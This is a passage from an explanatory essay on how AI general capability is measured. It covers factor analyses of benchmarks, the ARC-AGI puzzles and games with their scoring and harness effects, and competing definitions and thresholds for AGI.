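Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures a model's capabilities, but they used one because it was the simplest approach and they wanted to see if it worked. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. Its predictions were less accurate where companies seem to have different priorities. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On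 GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

### The general factor in people and in language models

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold, and they have argued for more than a century about why it occurs. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between mental tests as about 0.45 to 0.50.

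Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden dimensions that would produce the observed correlations between tests. The general factor, or *g*, is the single dimension that accounts for much of this correlation. If every pair of tests correlated at exactly *r*, one factor would account for a share *r* of the variation in scores. This is why *g* accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's results. The share therefore mostly restates the average correlation and does not explain why the tests correlate.

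Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical pattern that almost nobody disputes, from psychological *g*, a real capacity in the mind that causes the pattern. People often confuse the two. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern could arise without such a capacity. If each test draws on a large sample of many small abilities, any two tests will share some of them and their scores will correlate. A later theory, mutualism, holds that abilities start out separate and help one another grow, as reading helps a child learn history. Both theories predict a strong general factor even if no general ability causes it.

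Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in language models. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-copies, so they removed duplicates and models with similar names, which left 591. They chose 12 tests to represent reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?* that the average correlation between these tests was 0.73, and Krakauer reports that the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Both figures are well above those for people.

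The study has two weaknesses as evidence about intelligence. Even after the removals, many of the 591 models were adaptations of the same few originals, so they were far from independent. The tests also matched only loosely the categories of human ability they were assigned to. For example, Ilić and Gignac counted HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, as a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. They avoided calling their finding "artificial general intelligence" and left open whether the models showed intelligence or only learned achievement.

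Researchers disagree on how many further dimensions there are. Zhu notes that one team found three factors in 29 models and another found eight in 60. The number depends partly on the data and partly on the rule for deciding when a factor is too small to keep.

### Do benchmarks separate the abilities they name?

If benchmarks labeled "reasoning" and "knowledge" measure different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this by adapting Campbell and Fiske's tests of convergent and discriminant validity. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks under 11 concepts. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose scores depended too much on answer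 format. One of the latter four had instructions to answer in a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two-word answers.

Desai and colleagues ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings from capability benchmarks with the same label were similar, but except for summarization, they were about as similar to rankings from capability benchmarks with other labels. Rankings from safety benchmarks with the same label often differed, which could mean that the benchmarks are poor tests or that words like "bias" cover several different things.

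The researchers also analyzed individual answers on 37 of the benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two item-response models, one that gave each AI system a single ability for both benchmarks and one that gave it a separate ability for each. They then used both models to predict held-out answers and scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. A much higher AUC with separate abilities suggests that the two benchmarks measure different things.

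| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal of harmful requests | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Modelling separate abilities helped less for a knowledge benchmark paired with a reasoning benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks, so the labels do not mark two distinct abilities in these data. The last row of the table shows that the method can detect a difference, but in an easy case. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, which is called over-refusal, so the two scores move in opposite directions. The method might miss a smaller difference between two abilities that rise together, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of a dominant general dimension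 before looking for narrower ones.

They also found that how a benchmark is scored can matter more than the concept it tests. In a regression on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared score format had a coefficient of 0.275 in predicting how well two benchmarks agreed, against 0.138 for a shared concept. These coefficients are hard to trust because format and concept were almost the same variable: nearly all the refusal benchmarks used an AI model as the judge, and none of the reasoning benchmarks did. Better evidence comes from a refusal benchmark with multiple-choice questions, which grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with other refusal tests.

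BBQ is a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. The accuracy score on BBQ agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that this score is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new models. A suite of benchmarks can therefore look broader than it is if several of its tests measure much the same thing under different names.

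### One capability or many?

Zhu asked a similar question about economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work. On 6 July 2026, Zhu copied a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests all models in the same way, and kept 421 model configurations, counting a model at two reasoning settings as two. Only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the 12 were economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (command-line work), and two τ-Bench tests (conversation and the use of software tools). Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before analyzing the data.

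The structural test was whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. The 12 benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.79, and a standard check against random data supported keeping only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Newer models scored higher on this factor, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models. Removing the effect of release date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true change might have been zero. The check still supported only one factor after this adjustment, so the economic benchmarks failed the structural test.

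In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, to see whether using more than one dimension improves the forecast. The plain average of the 11 explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors predicted the scores better than this single number, explaining 80.8%. They reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the hidden scores have a variance of 1.

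The two tests give different results because they use different criteria. A second dimension counts as a factor only if it stands out from what random data would produce, which is difficult with only 96 configurations. A dimension that doesn't meet that criterion can still improve a forecast slightly. The improvement is not evidence that economic work is a special ability, because using three factors also improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average. Zhu also kept the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors when hiding each one, and did not run the stricter test of hiding all four at once.

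I don't put much weight on the 3.7-point gain, because Zhu found it with linear methods and tree-based methods reversed it. The linear methods fitted the data best, but the plan had not specified which to use. The firmer result is that a plain average of other benchmarks predicts most of the variation in scores on simulated work. Those scores come from tests on the same leaderboard, and Zhu says the result leaves open how well models would perform in real jobs.

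### From a general factor to general intelligence

Even if further studies confirm one dominant factor, that would not be enough to show that the models have general intelligence, although psychologists use that name for the corresponding human factor. A factor comes from correlations, which do not depend on how high the scores are. If every model's score on every benchmark dropped by 20 percentage points, the correlations and the factor would stay the same. Ilić and Gignac cite studies that found a general factor in dogs and deer. Gignac and a co-author had earlier proposed that AGI should mean the positive manifold itself, which would apply at every level of ability. This definition is consistent, but under it a group of very weak models would qualify as AGI if their scores happened to rise and fall together, and most people mean something else when they announce AGI.

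Benchmark scores can also correlate because newer models do better across the board. Imagine three generations of models that average 30%, 50% and 70% on both a mathematics test and a writing test. Within each generation, the two scores are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 8 points. Pooling all three generations would still produce a correlation of 0.81, about as high as Zhu's average. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between categories, but warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates will tend to correlate for this reason.

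Model size has a similar effect. Among the models Ilić and Gignac studied, the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Zhu describes a study by Kearns in which removing the effect of scale lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer adds that models learn from much the same internet text and that companies tune them to the same well-known benchmarks.

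The common dimension could still be real despite these findings. If making a model larger improves it at everything, then size is a cause of general ability, and subtracting the effect of size removes the ability we were trying to measure. Zhu makes the same point about release date, since newer models are better partly because of real progress. The key question is whether work on one ability improves the others.

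Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves a model at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in either world.

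Epoch AI found some evidence that scores on different benchmarks may rise together partly because developers work on many skills at once. In its principal component analysis, the first component captured about half the variation in scores. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit did not fully carry over to advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this evidence weak, which seems right.

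The pattern can also change with the models in the sample. Krakauer analyzed four benchmarks separately for successive periods. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when companies began to specialize in reasoning. Four models are far too few to establish a decline, as Krakauer acknowledges, and Zhu's larger sample from 2026 still has one dominant factor. But the possibility matters for claims about AGI, because a pattern found across a group of models may not hold for the next one. For example, a developer could train a system for mathematics alone, and it would break the pattern.

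Supporters of a single index can reasonably argue that it is useful if it predicts results that nobody used to build it, even if it doesn't reveal the nature of intelligence. Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with models' time horizons, meaning how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, finding an R² of 0.85 with the logarithm of the time horizon. The median R² for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. This is good evidence for using the index to compare models or fill in missing scores.

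A common factor is weaker evidence about tasks unlike those in the suite. Zhu set aside the only benchmark that used images because too few models had scores on it, so the factor in that study cannot show whether models that write well also interpret images well. Correlations can also miss an ability that every model lacks, even when a benchmark tests it, because all the models will score near zero, leaving no differences to correlate. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid such gaps by taking their list of abilities from a theory of human intelligence, but a suite drawn from existing AI benchmarks has no comparable list.

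Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. Outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, however, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for a model. Learning from experience is one candidate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve through repeated attempts, and reported that the systems struggled to improve.

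## Measuring how well systems learn unfamiliar tasks

A capability index measures what models can already do, and developers can raise most of its scores by training on more material of the same kind. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that AI researchers should instead measure how well systems learn unfamiliar tasks. He observed that engineers can give a system any level of skill at a task through enough built-in knowledge or training data, even if the system can't cope with anything new. DeepMind, for example, gave AlphaGo much of its early skill at Go by training it on records of human games.

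Skill at chess is better evidence of intelligence in people, who have to learn the game, than in a program that may owe its skill to the people who wrote it. Chollet concluded that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of skills. He thought people who accuse critics of moving the goalposts confuse the researchers' intelligence with that of the program they produced.

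### Chollet's definition

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks that nobody prepared it for. The definition covers a stated range of tasks, which he calls the scope. For each task, it takes into account the system's priors, meaning the relevant knowledge it starts with, and its experience, meaning the relevant information it takes in while learning. It also includes generalization difficulty, which is how much of the solution the system must work out beyond what its training already reveals. Leaving out some weights, a system that reaches the required level of skill on a task scores

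generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

and its intelligence is the average of these scores over the scope. Suppose two systems learn a card game equally well, and the generalization difficulty is 6 units for both. One starts with 1 unit of relevant knowledge and needs 2 units of experience, so it scores 6/3 = 2. The other starts with the same knowledge but needs 11 units of experience, so it scores 6/12 = 0.5. By this measure, the first is four times as intelligent on that task, although a test of skill would rate them equal.

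Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet based them on algorithmic information theory. That theory defines the information in something as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and no general procedure can find that length. Another difficulty is that outsiders don't know how much of a language model's training text is relevant to a given task. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as one sign of it.

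Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), only approximates his definition because it tries to keep priors and experience small and similar for everyone instead of measuring them. It does this with puzzles that require little knowledge and each have their own rule. In its first two versions, the score is the share of puzzles solved. Systems with similar scores can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, according to a cost analysis in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

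### A puzzle in the ARC style

An ARC puzzle typically has two to six examples. Each is a pair of colored grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Real puzzles use up to ten colors and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, but a small invented one shows how they work. R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty cell.

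```
Example 1           Example 2           Test

R . .     . . .     . B .     . . .     R . B
. . B  →  . . .     . R .  →  . B .     . . .  →  ?
. . .     R . B     . . .     . R .     B . .
```

The first example suggests that colored cells fall to the bottom. The second shows that a falling cell stops on top of another cell in its column. So in the test grid, the blue cell at the bottom left stays where it is, the red cell lands on top of it, and the other blue cell falls to the bottom right.

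A rule that red cells fall at most two places and blue cells at most one also fits both examples. Under that rule, the blue cell on the right would stop in the middle row. People hardly consider this rule because they already have an idea of how things fall. ARC's designers call such ideas Core Knowledge. The puzzles can depend on them and on notions such as persistent objects and symmetry, but not on language or school subjects.

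### From static puzzles to games

The original corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* describes an independent study of 1,729 people recruited online, who averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. Researchers assigned ten people to each evaluation puzzle, and for 99% of these puzzles, at least one of the ten found the solution.

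The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger helped little. Scores rose sharply only with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint this advance. The paper comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks.

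However, a system no longer needs broad ability to do well on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that learned from ARC data alone. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip, and it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. It scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Its designers had used training to produce skill at one kind of puzzle, as Chollet warned could happen.

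ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first version, but its rules combine several steps or give symbols a meaning. A puzzle takes people about 300 seconds on average, up from 30. ARC Prize tested more than 400 people, with about nine or ten trying each puzzle, and kept only the puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2.

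ARC Prize suspects that practice accounts for some of this progress. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colors, although the prompt didn't explain the code or mention ARC. A developer can also have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions that a program confirms are correct, which makes the puzzles on the test largely familiar.

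ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most five keys, plus an undo key and a way to select a cell. The player isn't told the rules, the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the first serves as a tutorial. Only 25 games are public, and ARC Prize made the other 110 harder and deliberately different from them. To check that two games were distinct, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. If they found one, the games were probably too alike.

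ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests on 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt at the game. When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means only that every game met this standard. In its data on the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest.

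### Counting actions

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player needs. An action is a move submitted to the game. Thinking costs nothing, however long it takes, so the score does not compare completion times. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the level score is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

The baseline, *h*, is the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level. If five people needed 14, 17, 20, 26 and 41 actions, *h* is 20. A machine that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. A machine that takes 16 would get 156%, which the cap reduces to 115%. (The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap too, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives the cap as 115%.) ARC Prize stops a machine at five times the baseline, here 100 actions, so a completed level earns at least 4%.

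Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. A machine that scores 115%, 100% and 64% on the first three levels and never completes the fourth gets (1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.64) / 15, or about 34%. It could not have scored more than 40%, the share of the total weight carried by the levels it completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

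People who gave up on a level don't count toward its baseline. The scores of 100% for humans and under 1% for AI also measure different things. The 100% counts games that at least two people finished, while the AI score is a squared measure of efficiency. OpenAI estimated from the public logs that the average human tester would score 48%, which is a much better figure to compare with a machine's. *momom2's shortform*, an online critique, calls the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get the result. That goes too far, because ARC Prize published its selection rule and its data for the public games.

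### From 0.50% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. This figure reflects a change to the scoring in April. Under the original scoring, which used the second-best human player as the baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

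The harness matters so much here because a game can take hundreds of moves, and the harness controls what information the model keeps from one move to the next. OpenAI looked into this after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could read its brief notes but had to work out much of the game again each turn.

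OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 played the harder private games, so the scores don't show which model is better.

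ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. The Standard harness, meant for comparing models, gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the visible notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction, so it shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed. These features helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness at any setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

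Some harnesses solve the games on the model's behalf. A team at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The Decoder reports that Chollet rules out such custom harnesses but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. The distinction is a good one. A strategy written for a few public games would not explain Astra's gain with the adapter, which covered nearly all the private games. The adapter also seems to make the comparison with people fairer, since people remember what they were thinking a move earlier. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should need only the Standard harness.

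With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. Astra kept track of the games in its own shorthand, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

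Astra was much less efficient with money. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's definition concerns information rather than money, and the number of actions is a closer measure of information than the dollar cost is. But anyone who says that Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" needs to specify which resource they are counting.

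Other companies soon caught up. *ARC Prize 2026*, a December news report (Faisal, 2026), gives the Standard harness scores of three later models. The adapter scores below for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 come from ARC Prize.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
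| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable's 97.7% is probably an adapter score. ARC Prize's list doesn't specify the harness, but its figures for the other models match their adapter scores. The four models have very similar adapter scores, but their Standard scores differ more, and Fable's is the highest.

### Objections

Counting only actions favors a player that can calculate a lot between moves. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and nothing changes while the player thinks. A machine that has worked out the rules can therefore test thousands of plans internally and submit only the best. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a separate experiment, Astra wrote a route-finding program for a maze game and others to predict how the guards would move. A new employee can't prepare for a conversation with a customer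 that way, because customers don't follow fixed rules. ARC Prize says the games do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

The content is also narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition of AGI tied to ARC may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. Results across the ARC versions give this some support. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, although both are supposed to test how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. The harness and the squared scoring may explain part of the difference. Researchers also disagree about what holds models back in the games. ARC Prize ruled out perception because Opus 4.6 could solve a game through the same text interface once it had the Duke harness, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception rather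 than planning determines the scores.

Some tasks outside ARC are still easy for people but not for Astra. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes 522 questions about images and video, such as whether a car will fit between parked cars or who in a room has unspoken authority. People got 93.1% right and Astra 53.6%. The test's makers attribute 94% of the models' errors to vision and only 5% to logic, so the result is consistent with Astra's success at learning games. But it counts against treating that success as evidence that Astra meets ARC Prize's definition of AGI, a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

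Targeted preparation is the most serious problem because it gives a system extra experience, the quantity Chollet most wanted to control. ARC-AGI-3 counts experience only from the first move of a game. If a developer had trained a model on a million similar games, the model would need few actions on the next one and would be scored as a fast learner. ARC Prize tries to report only systems without special preparation, but it tests commercial models through their developers' services and cannot inspect the training data. Making the private games different from the public ones reduces the advantage of practice but does not remove it.

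Contest entries suggest how far a purpose-built system can get. The best entry in a 2025 trial contest scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a team called Tufa Labs had won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using software that runs offline. That score is higher than Astra's on the Standard harness, though the two systems played different sets of private games. Hardly anyone would call the winning entry generally intelligent, so a score in that range is not enough evidence that any other system is.

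The 99.9% score became part of the argument that September over whether AGI had arrived, but ARC Prize wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI" and noted that it had said at launch that saturation would not be proof. ARC Prize had cited the gap between people and machines as evidence that AGI had not arrived, which treats passing the test as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. It designs each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A version built around the weaknesses of one generation of models can show when those weaknesses are gone, but it was not meant to cover everything people can learn.

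ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027, according to Faisal, and will focus on tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as "open-ended innovation" in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. A program can check whether a player has finished a level of ARC-AGI-3 and count the moves, but ARC Prize will need another way to judge whether an idea is new and good.

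## Definitions and thresholds used to declare general intelligence

A score such as Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 becomes a claim about AGI only when combined with a definition of AGI. The definition must specify which tasks count, which people set the standard and how many tasks a system may fail. Definitions have differed on these points from the start. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2024) traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, a co-author of *Position*, popularized a looser definition of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

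### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only matches human performance, or that needs a person to direct each step, does not meet this definition.

"Most" is harder to define. Suppose an economy has 60 manual workers who earn $30,000 each and 40 office workers who earn $120,000 each. A system that outperforms all the office workers but none of the manual workers can do 40% of the jobs, but those jobs account for 73% of the wages. The system is AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to jobs.

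Morris and colleagues like the Charter's definition because it concerns what a system can do rather than how it works, and because economic value offers a possible yardstick. They object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. They also point out that law or custom may prevent a system from doing valuable work it is capable of, so measuring the value it produces would understate its ability.

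It is also unclear whether physical work counts. The Charter's wording includes it, but Morris and colleagues took OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company did not mean it to. Fortune (2025) paraphrases OpenAI's public definition as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. That standard is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and only requires matching human performance. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a description that doesn't mention work.

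### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid that rates systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. They placed the example systems in the grid in September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
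|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator software | People hired online to do small tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
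| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

From level 2 upward, the comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. The choice of group can greatly change a system's rating. GPT-4's bar exam score would count as Expert against the February candidates but would just miss Competent against those who passed.

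A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on "most" cognitive tasks, including learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. Suppose a system beats the median skilled adult on 70 of 100 tasks. It is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but only an Emerging AGI if it means 90%. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share counts as "most", though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They also propose no benchmark, because nobody can list every task a general intelligence could do. They instead recommend a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks.

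The grid can't be used to judge whether a system is AGI until someone specifies the tasks and the share, but it does make some disagreements easier to see. People who say "AGI" without naming a level may be arguing about systems three levels apart. Morris and colleagues place the Charter's definition at about level 4 and most other well-known definitions at level 2. Two other researchers claimed in 2023 that language models were already AGI, which fits level 1.

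### The ten-ability battery

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test results. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities below those. Most major IQ tests now follow the theory.

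The battery gives ten broad abilities 10 points each, and a total of 100% means AGI. It is a set of task descriptions with examples, not a fixed dataset, so anyone can test a system by hand and publish an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
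| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Speed is one of the ten abilities, and it covers only simple tasks. It has ten parts worth 1 point each, including reading, copying text, reacting to a signal and drawing circles with a mouse. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earned 3 points, for reading, writing and arithmetic. They earned nothing for the other seven parts, several of which involve images or sound. GPT-4 could not process these, and GPT-5 processed them slowly. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person gets the same point as one that reads at human speed. Speed therefore cannot make up for missing abilities, and a slow system that could do everything else would still score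 90%.

The zeros for long-term memory storage have drawn the most criticism. The tests check, for example, whether a model remembers the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. *A bad definition of AGI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the testers disabled external tools, which made a zero inevitable. It adds that even if some AGIs would score 100%, others might not, because they could do the same work by other means.

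Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". For instance, a model can reread a huge record of past conversations, but this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. The criticism is reasonable, since a person who loses a notebook still remembers most of the job. But if the workaround became efficient and reliable, a system could do everything its users wanted and still not qualify as general intelligence under the definition. GPT-5 would fall short either way, because full marks for memory storage would have raised its total to only 67%.

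The threshold is also higher than the words "well-educated adult" suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, so an ordinary graduate could fall short. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the list of abilities comes from a theory that AI researchers cannot revise to suit a result. They can still choose how to adapt human tests to machines, set the weights and combine the scores.

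### Averaging when one ability is near zero

Adding up points lets a strength in one ability offset a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way of combining them. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalized mean is

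*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1, *M*ₚ is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0 it is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 10% on the tenth gets 91% with the ordinary average, 79% with the geometric mean and 53% with the harmonic mean. Fourati averages *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5's total of 58% in the scores he used drops to 24%, and GPT-4's drops from 27% to 7%.

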